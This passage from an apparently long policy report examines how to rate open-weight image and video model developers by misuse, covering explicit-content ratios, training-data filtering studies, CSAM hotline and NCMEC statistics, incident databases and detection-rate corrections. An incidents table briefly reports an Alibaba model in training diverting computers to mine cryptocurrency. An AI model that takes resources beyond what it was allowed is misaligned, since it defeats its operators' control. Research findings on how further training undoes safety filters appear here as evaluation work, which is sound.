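| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 | One sentence on data filtering |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | – | Licence terms |
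| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 | Licence terms |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 0.46 | – | – | Licence terms |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | 0.30 | 0.71 | – | Licence terms |
| CogVideoX | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.61 | Unspecified filtering and testing, by email |
| Mochi 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | None |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 | None |
| Cosmos | 0.01 | 0.83 | – | Testing for sexual content; licence terms |
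| SeedVR2 | 0.00 | 0.82 | – | None |

Reported safeguards do not predict lower Reddit ratios in this sample. The median ratio is 0.46 for the seven model families with some reported safeguard and 0.04 for the three with none. Wan 2.x has the highest ratio, although it is one of only two families whose developers mentioned filtering their data. Of the four families with the lowest ratios, only Cosmos has a reported safeguard. Its developer described having testers try to get sexual content out of it.

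The table is not good evidence that saying nothing protects a model, because four of the seven reported only licence terms, which stop nobody. It also provides little evidence about the precautions that matter most: training a model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, and testing it after further training. No developer reported any of these, so they can't explain why one model differs from another. The mismatch is therefore evidence against grading developers on what they write, but it doesn't show whether good safeguards work.

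The models also have different purposes. NVIDIA built Cosmos for robotics and other "physical AI", and SeedVR2 restores existing video. People would probably make less pornography with either than with a general video generator, however careful the developers were.

The ratios are unreliable because they vary widely between sources. LTX-Video is one of the least disproportionately explicit models on Reddit, where it scores 0.04, and one of the most in the Civitai model search, where it scores 2.33. Cosmos scores 0.01 on Reddit and 0.83 on Civitai. Across the nine families with both figures, the rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.17, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, so a process score could hardly predict both.

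The search terms may explain some of this. Kamachee and colleagues searched for Cosmos using "Cosmos", for Mochi 1 using "mochi" (also a rice cake) and for Wan 2.x using "Wan" (also a surname). On an AI art forum, a search for "Cosmos" presumably returns many pictures of galaxies, which would raise the SFW count and lower the ratio.

Each ratio also depends on which other models are in the survey. Dropping Wan 2.x from the Reddit figures raises HunyuanVideo's ratio from 0.70 to about 0.98. A rater who wants to track a model from year to year would do better to publish the raw counts.

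Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers who skip data filtering and other safeguards foreseeably contribute to harm. They may well be right, but the experiments they cite support this better than their survey does. They infer from high NSFW use that the safeguards on Wan 2.x and three other model families were ineffective. That is a reasonable guess, but a rater can't then use the same figures to show that weak safeguards lead to high use. They acknowledge that, with so little disclosure, they could not directly analyse how safeguards relate to harm.

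### Explicit content as a stand-in for abuse

The survey also measures NSFW use rather than NCII itself, because searching for actual NCII would raise legal and ethical problems. NSFW covers both lawful explicit videos of invented adults and explicit videos of real women who never agreed to them. Kamachee and colleagues assume that a model's use for the first tracks its use for the second. They mention cartoons as a weak point in this assumption, since some image models specialise in explicit drawings, though they saw no sign of this among the ten video families.

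Their own comparison with a closed model gives a reason for doubt. In November 2025 they ran the Reddit count for xAI's Grok Imagine, which deliberately allows explicit video, and got a ratio of 0.58, against 1.39 for Wan 2.x. (The main table gives Wan 2.x a ratio of 2.54, so they evidently calculated it differently there.) In late December, people used Grok's image-editing feature to make up to 7,751 non-consensual sexualised pictures an hour. That was a different feature, but a rater reassured about Grok by the lower ratio would have been badly wrong.

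In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable derivatives meant to depict identifiable people, with almost 15 million downloads in total. Many had tags or descriptions indicating that they were for sexual images. This measure is closer to the harm than the NSFW share, so a similar count for each original model, adjusted for popularity, would be a better test of process scores.

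### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion is closer to an experiment because the filtering of its training data went from loose to strict between versions. The 1.x models, released from August to October 2022, were trained on web images that included a good deal of explicit material. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI removed adult content with an automatic filter. The company has not disclosed how it treated such content for Stable Diffusion XL, released in July 2023.

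Kamachee and colleagues counted the derivatives of each generation on Civitai and gave the ratio of NSFW to SFW models. This ratio is the NSFW count divided by the SFW count, unlike the ratio for the video models, which compares shares. Dividing the NSFW count by the ratio gives the SFW count, which they don't report in their text.

| Generation | NSFW models | NSFW-to-SFW ratio | SFW models (derived) |
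|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| XL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

The number of NSFW models fell about 200-fold from 1.x to 2.x, mostly because few people adopted 2.x for any purpose, not because of filtering. The number of SFW models fell too, about 80-fold, and a pornography filter shouldn't by itself discourage people from making those.

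The remaining reduction is still worthwhile. If 2.x had the same ratio of NSFW to SFW derivatives as 1.x, its roughly 930 SFW models would have come with about 456 NSFW ones. It had 186, or 59 percent fewer. For a rater estimating how filtering affects what people do with a model once they have chosen to use it, that figure is a better starting point than the 200-fold drop.

Searches for explicit images on Civitai show an even bigger gap, with more than 179,000 hits for 1.x and 128 for 2.x. Kamachee and colleagues give no matching count of ordinary images, so the same correction isn't possible.

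### Whether the filter drove users away

If the filter is what made 2.x unpopular, one could argue that it deserves credit for the whole 200-fold drop. There is some evidence that the filter did make 2.x unpopular. Stability AI admits in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The filter had removed many harmless photographs along with the explicit ones. Users also complained about the missing nudity, and Kamachee and colleagues quote one who wrote that the community abandoned 2.0 for that reason.

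But Stability AI also replaced the text encoder, the part of the model that turns a written request into numbers, at the same time. Users found that they could no longer easily generate pictures of celebrities or imitate particular artists. Fortune (2022) reports that Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, attributed the change in explicit content to the data cleaning and the other losses to the encoder. Someone who wanted art in a particular illustrator's style therefore had a reason to stay with 1.5 that was unrelated to pornography.

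Version 2.1 provides a rough check on whether the overstrict filter was the main problem. It came out on 7 December 2022, within weeks of 2.0, with the new encoder but a filter that *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) describes as much more lenient. Stability AI said it was again good at pictures of people. If the filter had been the main problem, users should have come back, yet the 2.x models together ended up with only about 1,100 derivatives on Civitai. Users may have already made up their minds by then. The filter probably drove away some users, but nobody can say how many, and a rater shouldn't attribute the entire drop to it.

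Even if the filter did explain all of it, this would be an odd success, because a developer could reduce misuse just as much by releasing a model that produces worse images, such as one that draws hands badly.

### Tests and use pointing opposite ways

Stable Diffusion XL has the highest ratio of NSFW to SFW derivatives of the three generations, but it had the smallest share of images flagged as unsafe in a laboratory test. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL on the same 1,334 prompts, chosen because they were likely to produce unsafe images, and generated ten images per prompt with each model. An automatic checker flagged 20.9 percent of the images from 1.5, 14.4 percent from 2.1 and 11.3 percent from XL.

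These findings are compatible because Wu and colleagues tested the models as released, while the Civitai counts cover the models people later built from them. XL was a better model, and more people wanted to build on it.

The two teams also drew opposite conclusions about what Stability AI had done. Wu and colleagues saw fewer unsafe pictures and guessed that the company had filtered XL's training data. Kamachee and colleagues saw many explicit derivatives and inferred that it had gone back to training on explicit images. At least one guess is wrong, and a rater who gave or withheld marks based on either would be grading the company on something nobody outside it knows.

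### How far filtering lasts when anyone can retrain the model

Controlled experiments avoid these problems because the researchers do the filtering themselves. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the same image model on datasets with different proportions of unsafe images, which included violence, weapons, self-harm and sex. They then had each version generate 10,000 images, 90% of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content.

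With no unsafe training images, 16.6 percent of the generated pictures were unsafe. This rose to 20.6 percent when 1.2 percent of the training images were unsafe, and to 26.4 percent when 9.6 percent were. Filtering reduced nudity and sexual content the most. On ordinary prompts, about 1 percent of the pictures were unsafe regardless of the training data, so a rater who tested only ordinary prompts would have seen no benefit from filtering.

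This is good evidence that filtering changes what a model produces. When Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a collection of one million instead of eight million, unsafe output rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent. The proportion of unsafe images left in the data mattered more than the number, so a rater should ask developers for that proportion. The number of images a developer deleted is much less informative. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality, whereas the filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0 did, probably because Friedrich and colleagues removed only 1.2 percent of their images and so lost few harmless ones.

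But even after the researchers discarded every training image that any of four automatic judges flagged as unsafe, 13.6 percent of the pictures the model generated were unsafe. This was apparently because the model could combine harmless things it had learned into something harmful. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) had found much the same with Stable Diffusion 2.0, which could still produce nudity despite filtering.

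The benefit also shrank after further training that wasn't meant to undo the filter. Friedrich and colleagues further trained each model on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four judges considered safe. Unsafe output from the fully filtered model rose by 8.7 percentage points, to 25.3 percent, which was still lower than for the unfiltered versions. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image models, but these results are unfavorable to developers who rely on filtering.

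Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, examined the precaution of keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, because a model trained on both might combine them. Child-safety groups recommend this precaution, and several large companies have promised to take it. The researchers could not lawfully test for CSAM, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, and had people judge the pictures.

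The first problem was that the best of more than 20 automatic methods detected only 94 percent of the children, which would leave millions of pictures of them in a dataset of the usual size. Models that Creţu and colleagues trained on the filtered data needed more attempts to produce the stand-in than models trained on unfiltered data, but never more than 12 for a high chance of success. The children also looked at least six years older. After a little further training on pictures of children, the filtered models needed about as many attempts as the unfiltered ones, and the age gap shrank to two years.

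A better detector wouldn't solve this. A separate test used a cartoon character to represent a concept that a filter had removed perfectly, and further training was enough to teach the model that concept. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. Filtering also made one model worse at drawing playgrounds, and filtered models drew mothers as older women.

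The researchers acknowledge that glasses are a weak stand-in for CSAM, which is more complex than a face with glasses. Their models were also small and dated by current standards. But the basic finding is hard to dismiss, because further training is how people teach an open model anything new.

Kamachee and colleagues accept that a user can always retrain a filtered model, but argue that the extra effort matters because many of the people who make abusive images are teenagers with few technical skills. They compare it with online piracy, where hiding pirate sites from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent even though determined users could still find the sites. The comparison is flawed because only one person has to retrain the model and upload it, and after that a teenager only needs to know how to download it.

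Stable Diffusion 2.x suggests that the release process only partly predicts misuse. The Decoder reports that when users protested the filtering of explicit content, Mostaque replied that they could train it back in themselves. Some did, but only 186 NSFW derivatives appeared on Civitai, perhaps because 1.5 was still available. A filter that is easy to undo may therefore reduce misuse of one developer's model without reducing misuse across all developers' models.

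Evidence from other kinds of model is also inconclusive. Casper and colleagues report that filtering whole scientific fields out of a language model's training data seems to have a more lasting effect than filtering out attitudes such as toxicity. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the result for scientific fields, arguing that much of the apparent resistance to tampering comes from technical features of the model unrelated to the missing data.

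### Which steps deserve points

On this evidence, a rater who wants to predict misuse should give no points for licence terms or for a filter that the user can delete. Data filtering deserves some points if the developer discloses enough for others to check it. It deserves more for removing sexual content than for removing hate or self-harm content, where Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering had little effect.

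The largest share of the rating should probably go to how well a model's safeguards survive further training, since people do train popular open models further. None of the ten video developers reported testing this, but raters can run the test themselves because the weights are public. Kamachee and colleagues cite one 2025 method that kept image models from relearning explicit content through as many as 2,500 steps of further training. A laboratory could use lawful adult material to measure how many steps any released model withstands, and publish the figure. However, nobody has yet shown that models with higher figures are misused less.

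To find out whether the release process predicts misuse, someone would have to score releases from documents and tests alone, before looking at how people used them, and then compare the scores with a popularity-adjusted count of abusive derivatives. Ten models would be too few, because a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.65 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Reliably detecting a moderate correlation of 0.5 takes about 30 models. The ten video families and the 17 open-weight image models whose output Friedrich and colleagues compared would together come close to 30, if their developers disclosed enough to score.

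## Gathering the record of misuse and allowing for what goes undetected

Nobody keeps a list of misuse sorted by AI developer. A rater has to assemble one from sources that exist for other purposes: hotlines that help remove abusive images, surveys of hosting sites, companies' reports about their own users, and databases of news stories. Each source counts something different and covers only part of what happens. The part that goes unrecorded also differs in size between developers, which can distort the ranking. A company that runs its model as a service can search its logs for misuse, but a developer has no such logs when people run its model on their own computers.

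### Child-protection hotlines

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity whose analysts assess suspected child sexual abuse material and work to get it off the internet. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that they assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as showing realistic child sexual abuse. They found 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, up from 13 in 2024.

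These figures are better than most because trained people looked at the material. But the trend depends on what one counts. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the combined total of images and videos rose by only 14 percent. The number of reports containing such material rose much faster, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). If the IWF counted both years in the same way, its figures imply that the number of images alone fell.

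| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos | about 7,040 (derived) | 8,029 | up 14% |
| Videos only | 13 | 3,443 | up 265-fold |
| Images only | about 7,030 (derived) | about 4,590 (derived) | down 35% |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | up 154% |

The fall in images didn't last. The IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Raters should choose the unit before seeing these numbers, because choosing it afterward would let them support almost any claim about the trend.

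Hotlines also miss AI images that are realistic enough to pass for photographs. The IWF's analysts can often tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know that the event never happened. If they don't recognise the child, they may well record the image as a photograph. A developer whose model makes more convincing images could therefore have fewer recorded cases.

Victims are another source. In Britain, children can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, the figures include images made with ordinary photo editing, so they don't show that AI was involved. Still, a child may report a picture that circulated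 only among classmates, which no hotline would otherwise have found.

### Amazon's million reports

In the United States, companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material that they become aware of to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes the reports to the police. NCMEC began tracking reports linked to generative AI in 2023. It received 4,700 that year, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

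NCMEC's reporting form has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI", and *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by Riana Pfefferkorn, describes how people misread it. In July 2025, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them. The press release for a Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading.

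In January 2026 Bloomberg reporters found out what Amazon had been reporting to NCMEC. Their story, reprinted in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), explains that Amazon had scanned data it gathered for training AI models. An automatic tool used digital fingerprints called hashes to compare the files with a database of known abuse images of real victims. Amazon removed the matches before training and reported them. The company said none of the reports concerned AI-generated material.

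Many of the reports probably didn't concern CSAM either. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately set the tool to flag too much, which "yields a high percentage of false positives". NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of this only the week before. It also said that the reports contained neither the file nor its hash, which left investigators unable to act on them.

By the end of 2025, Amazon's AI division had sent more than 1.1 million such reports. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the rest.

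| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training data | over 1.1 million |
| Other training data | over 12,000 |
| Users putting an existing abuse file through an AI tool | over 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from a file and a written request | over 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chatbots | over 3,000 |
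| Some link to AI, but too little detail to classify | over 133,000 |

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports about offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made CSAM, which matches the sum of the three rows about users and CSAM. The row for people who actually generated or possessed it has about 7,000 reports, or roughly one in 200 of the original 1.5 million. Pfefferkorn concluded in January that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume", which fits the 7,000 but not the 182,000. The 133,000 unclassified reports could belong to any category.

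Ranking companies by AI-related reports to NCMEC in mid-2025 would have placed Amazon worst by a wide margin and OpenAI second worst, with 75,000 reports. Amazon would have ranked worst because it cleaned its training data, which most checklists reward. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic told Bloomberg that they scan their training data too, but NCMEC said that companies other than Amazon had made only a handful of reports from such scans. Amazon deserves criticism for sending reports that nobody could use, but that failure is unrelated to how people use its models.

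The table also has no row for open-weight developers, and it would be hard to add one because companies report what they find on their own servers. When someone runs a downloaded model at home, there is no report unless they upload the result to a site, and then that site makes the report.

### Derivatives on distribution platforms

Surveys of hosting sites measure open-weight misuse more directly, because they count the altered models themselves. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 derivatives, nearly all on Civitai, where uploaders can tag a model "Celebrity". They first checked that models with this tag were almost always meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people, then collected every model with the tag. To judge how many were meant for sexual images, they searched the tags and descriptions for words such as "porn", without generating any pictures.

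They collected 15,349 derivatives of the Stable Diffusion and Flux image-model families from Civitai and Hugging Face, and read the names and descriptions to find those meant to depict real people. Of the 2,000 such models they analysed in detail, 96 percent targeted women. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

This method is useful to a rater because anyone can repeat it and because uploaders often name the original model, which lets the rater link the count to particular developers. Hawkins and colleagues found, for example, that people began making such derivatives faster after Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024.

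The survey counts tools, though, rather than the images people make with them. People might make a hundred thousand abusive images with one derivative and none with another, and the almost 15 million downloads don't show how the models were used. Civitai prohibits sexual images of identifiable people, so someone who uploads a model for that purpose has a good reason to leave it out of the description. The count also covers only public models. In December 2025 the IWF's analysts found 202 models in a single offenders' forum, some of them made to depict known victims, and no survey of Civitai would include those. If a hosting site deletes its abusive derivatives, the survey figure will drop at once, even though people keep the copies they already have.

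### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors build, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both collect news reports of harm involving AI. They are a poor basis for comparing developers, even though they cover every kind of harm and often name the company.

News editors choose stories that are surprising or controversial, and few of those stories reach the AI Incident Database. Almost all that do are in English. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that such collections typically reflect how people report more than how often things happen. Even the number of articles attached to an incident is a bad measure of how much attention it got. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that Tesla and Facebook were the most frequently named deployers in the database, with 39 and 36 incidents, or about 6 percent each. Journalists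 follow both household names closely. Few English-language reporters pay as much attention to DeepSeek or Z.ai, and fewer still to an anonymous person who uploads derivative models.

The bias also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tried to build an index of AI incidents for insurers, notes that public interest in AI brings in more reports, but journalists stop covering individual incidents as AI becomes routine. The paper's guess is that underreporting is much the larger effect.

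Databases often leave out the model's developer, which a rater of open-weight developers needs to know. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors, and linked each incident only to whoever provided or deployed the AI system. If an app runs on someone else's open model, the incident is linked to the company behind the app. Adding the model's developer didn't change that paper's results, but it would greatly change a rating of model developers. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) gathered 1,331 incidents involving children from three databases and didn't record the provider at all. Its sources favour sudden, alarming events that reach a court or a newspaper, so slower harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot hardly appear.

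Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, give an idea of how much the databases miss. They looked at how many conversations involved a chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, American users who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had entries for two individual people in 2024 and six in 2025, plus a few broad entries, such as one about an OpenAI statement on its users. The broad entries raised the possible number of people harmed in 2025 to between 10,014 and 110,025.

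The OECD monitor returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

They then used OpenAI's published figures and data on how many people use chatbots to estimate the true number of bad conversations, which came to about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By that estimate, the AI Incident Database had an individual entry for only one or two in every million. This case is extreme because most such conversations stay private and many do no visible damage, but it shows that a count of incidents can be far below the true number.

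Mengesha and colleagues also estimated that 4 million conversations on the subject took place in total in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. So the share that went badly fell from about 60 percent to about a third, even though the number that went badly rose. Anyone looking only at that number would have concluded that chatbots were getting worse.

Non-consensual sexual deepfakes are, in their view, already too common for incident reports to measure, and they recommend surveys of the population instead.

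### What developers find in their own logs

A company that hosts its model can discover misuse that no journalist or hotline would find. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* lists several examples under its incidents indicator. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service and traced it to a group it described as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified those affected and published a report. If the group had used a downloaded model instead, the victims might have discovered the break-ins, but probably not which model the attackers had used.

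Logs can also be evidence of a company's own failures. Before an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the attacker's conversations and recommended telling the police, but OpenAI only closed the account. This counts seriously against OpenAI, and the public can know about it because the company had a record of the conversations.

The table shows one incident for each of seven companies in the Index and how people found out about it.

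| Company | Incident | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations | The company's monitoring |
| OpenAI | A future killer discussed violence with ChatGPT | Employees read the conversations |
| xAI | Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children | The images appeared publicly on X |
| Alibaba Cloud | A model in training diverted computers to mine cryptocurrency | The company's firewall |
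| DeepSeek | A database exposed more than a million records | Outside security researchers |
| Mistral | Hackers stole 450 code repositories | The hackers threatened to leak them |
| Z.ai | An app collected more user data than users had authorised | A Chinese government agency |

None of the open-weight developers' entries concerns downloaded weights, most likely because nobody was in a position to report misuse. Treating the entries as a record of misuse would therefore make releasing weights look like the safest thing a company can do. Alibaba also released Wan 2.x, which had the largest share of explicit Reddit hits in Kamachee and colleagues' survey, and at least some of those videos were very likely abusive.

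Companies' own reports can make the most diligent companies look worse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that a company which spends more on detection will find more, and that its disclosures include harms it prevented. A blocked attempt on a hosted service may therefore enter the record, while a completed crime on a home computer does not. Companies can also choose what to publish. If two hosted services have equal amounts of misuse but only one looks for it and reports it, a rater who deducts points for each report will encourage the other to stay silent.

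### Why outsiders could count Grok's images

Grok is a closed system, but outsiders could measure its misuse better than that of any open model because users requested sexualised images on the social network X and Grok posted them there. According to Bloomberg figures cited by the Future of Life Institute, Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one 24-hour period. Other researchers estimated that it produced about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including about 23,000 of children.

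That is nearly three times the number of AI-generated items that the IWF assessed as criminal in all of 2025. The comparison is rough, because the researchers counted sexualised images and the IWF applies a stricter legal test. But it suggests that only a small share of the total reaches a hotline.

xAI blamed the users at first. On 15 January 2026 it announced that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing. Investigators then found that the separate Grok app would still do it. This matters for anyone keeping count, because pictures made in the app stay out of sight until somebody posts them. A fall in the public figure after 15 January could mean that abuse had declined or that it had moved to the app.

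The logs also helped with enforcement. Techdirt reports that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make CSAM, in some cases after X reported them to NCMEC. The arrests count against xAI's model as documented misuse, but those that followed X's reports are also evidence that X's reporting works at least some of the time.

### Hospitals that look harder for blood clots

Hospital ratings have had the same problem. Surgery can cause blood clots in the veins, which can be fatal. American hospitals publish their clot rates as a measure of quality, and in 2013 these rates were about to affect hospitals' income. But doctors find many clots only by scanning for them, so a hospital that scans more patients will report more clots, an effect researchers call surveillance bias.

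*Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) measured this bias using records of 954,926 surgical patients from 2,786 hospitals. The researchers divided the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned patients for clots. The group that scanned least did 32 scans per 1,000 patients and found 5.0 clots, while the group that scanned most did 167 and found 13.5, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in patients' risk.

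Part of the gap could arise because doctors order more scans when more patients have symptoms, but other results make this unlikely to explain all of it. Hospitals with the highest scores for size and accreditation gave patients the recommended preventive treatment more often than those with the lowest scores (95.5 percent against 93.3 percent), yet they reported more clots (6.4 per 1,000 patients against 4.8). Across all hospitals, those with better preventive care tended to report slightly higher clot rates.

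If careful developers also look harder for misuse, they will find more of it, and testing process scores against recorded misuse will make good process appear to cause misuse.

Simply dividing by effort doesn't fix the bias. The hospitals that scanned most did about five times as many scans as those that scanned least but found fewer than three times as many clots, presumably because everyone scans the obvious cases first. Dividing clots by scans would make the hospitals that scanned most look about twice as safe as the others, which is just as misleading in the opposite direction. A rater needs to know a company's detection rate, meaning the share of real cases that somebody finds. For the same reason, the size of the company's monitoring team can't be used as a substitute for that rate.

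### Correcting for detection and use

If a rater knew that share, the correction would be simple. Dividing the recorded cases by the detection rate gives an estimate of all cases, and dividing again by the amount of use gives a rate that one can compare between models:

$$\text{misuse per use} = \frac{\text{recorded cases}}{\text{detection rate}} \div \text{number of uses}$$

A, B and C are three hypothetical developers. A hosts its model, and investigators find half of the misuse. B and C publish their weights, and investigators find one in 20 cases of misuse. People use A's and B's models 100 million times a year each, and C's 400 million times.

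| Developer | Recorded cases | Detection rate | Estimated cases | Uses | Cases per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.5 | 80 | 100 million | 0.8 |
| B | 10 | 0.05 | 200 | 100 million | 2.0 |
| C | 10 | 0.05 | 200 | 400 million | 0.5 |

A looks four times as bad as the other two on the raw count, but after the correction B is the worst and C the best.

Whether to divide by use depends partly on what the rating is for. B and C have the same estimated number of victims, and the popularity of C's model does nothing to help its victims. A child-protection agency would care about the 200 victims. A rater comparing how carefully two companies built their models would care more about the rate, for the same reason that Kamachee and colleagues used NSFW-to-SFW ratios and raters of corporate social responsibility sometimes adjust for company size.

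Nobody knows the detection rate for misuse of downloaded models. If it could be anywhere between 0.02 and 0.2, A's figure stays at 0.8, while the others vary widely.

| Detection rate for B and C | B, per million uses | C, per million uses | Order, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.0 | 1.25 | A, C, B |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.5 | C, A, B |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.25 | C, A, B |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | C, B, A |

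A can be the best, the middle or the worst of the three. The table also uses one detection rate for both B and C, though their rates might differ. If C's model is popular among people who post their pictures openly and B's among people who don't, the rates could differ by a factor of ten, and then all six rankings would be consistent with the evidence.

A rater can still say which order is most likely. If each rate varies independently and every value in the range is equally plausible on a logarithmic scale, the original order of C, A, B has about a 64 percent chance of being right, and B has about an 80 percent chance of being worse than A. These probabilities are useful, but a published league table would list B last without showing how uncertain that is.

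Small numbers add more doubt. Even if the detection rate were exactly 0.05, investigators could by chance record ten cases when the expected number was five or 18. Where they have recorded none, as with the Index's open-weight developers, the formula gives zero whatever the detection rate. A rater should not report zero, because with a detection rate of 0.05, a model with 58 real cases would still have a 5 percent chance of an empty record. The rater should publish that sort of upper limit instead.

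Some recorded cases aren't misuse of the model, as with Amazon, and scaling them up to allow for undetected cases magnifies the mistake. The number of uses is also a guess for open-weight models. Hosting sites count downloads, but one person may download a model and never open it while another makes thousands of pictures with it. If the true number of uses is three times the estimate, the result is off by a factor of three, just as it would be if the detection rate were off by that much. Mengesha and colleagues' method is especially hard to apply to deliberate abuse, because attackers declare nothing and their failed attempts go unreported.

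### Estimating the detection rate

Epidemiologists often estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two lists, a method called capture-recapture. Suppose a hotline has 60 cases involving some model, the police have 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The hotline found 12 of the 40 police cases, so its detection rate is about 0.3, and the total is about 60 divided by 0.3, or 200.

The overlap between hotline and police cases can show how many cases go undetected only if appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. But many police cases began as hotline reports, since NCMEC referred more than 18.8 million reports to law enforcement in 2025. These referrals inflate the overlap and make detection look better than it is. A rater would have to leave out police cases that began with a referral, and even then both lists would miss people who never share their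 images and are never caught.

For a more direct check, police could compare the AI-generated images on an offender's seized computer with those a hotline already had on file. The share already on file would give a detection rate for images, though only for the kind of offender the police catch.

One real comparison of this type comes from NCMEC, whose staff labelled more than 158,000 of the images and videos in its reports as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. The companies that sent those reports labelled just over 11,000, or about 7 percent as many, although the reporting form has had an option for this since October 2023. This measures whether companies recognise and label AI material they have already found, so their detection rate for all such material must be lower still.

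Surveys avoid most of these problems because they don't depend on anyone making a report. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 13 percent of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake and another in which 15 percent of American high-school students had heard of one depicting somebody connected with their school. "Experienced" may include seeing one, so the British figure isn't a count of victims. But 13 percent of British teenagers is hundreds of thousands of people, and Report Remove received only 397 reports of suspected fakes in 2025. A better survey would ask respondents whether someone had made such an image of them and whether they had told anyone. Few victims could say which model produced the picture, so a rater could use a survey to estimate an overall detection rate but not one for each developer.

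Companies that offer a particular open model as an online service could check a random sample of requests and publish the share that sought abusive images. People with something to hide would presumably rather run the model on their own computers, so the published share would be a minimum for downloaded copies. Such checks would need the hosts' cooperation and strict protection for users' privacy.

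Whatever the method, the estimate shouldn't come from the developer, because under the formula a company does better by claiming to catch more misuse. If A said its monitoring found 80 percent of misuse instead of 50, its rate would drop from 0.8 to 0.5 per million though nothing had changed. An outside auditor could test such a claim by sending lawful, clearly marked test requests through the service and counting how many the monitoring caught.

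Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, meaning that the highest value is over 100 times the lowest. The top of B's range of 0.5 to 5.0 cases per million uses is only 10 times the bottom, so a rater could publish it as a range. If the detection rate might be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.2, the range would run from 0.5 to 100, a 200-fold difference, and the rater should leave B's misuse score blank.

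## Tracing misuse to a developer

Before counting an abusive image from a hotline against a developer, a rater has to find out which model produced it and decide who is responsible for that model. These questions need different evidence. Even if a laboratory proved that an image came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, responsibility would still be disputed, because several organisations contributed to the model and the one most people associate with it denies releasing it. With other models, everyone agrees who the developer is, but nobody can show that the model was involved.

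### The chain from training data to image

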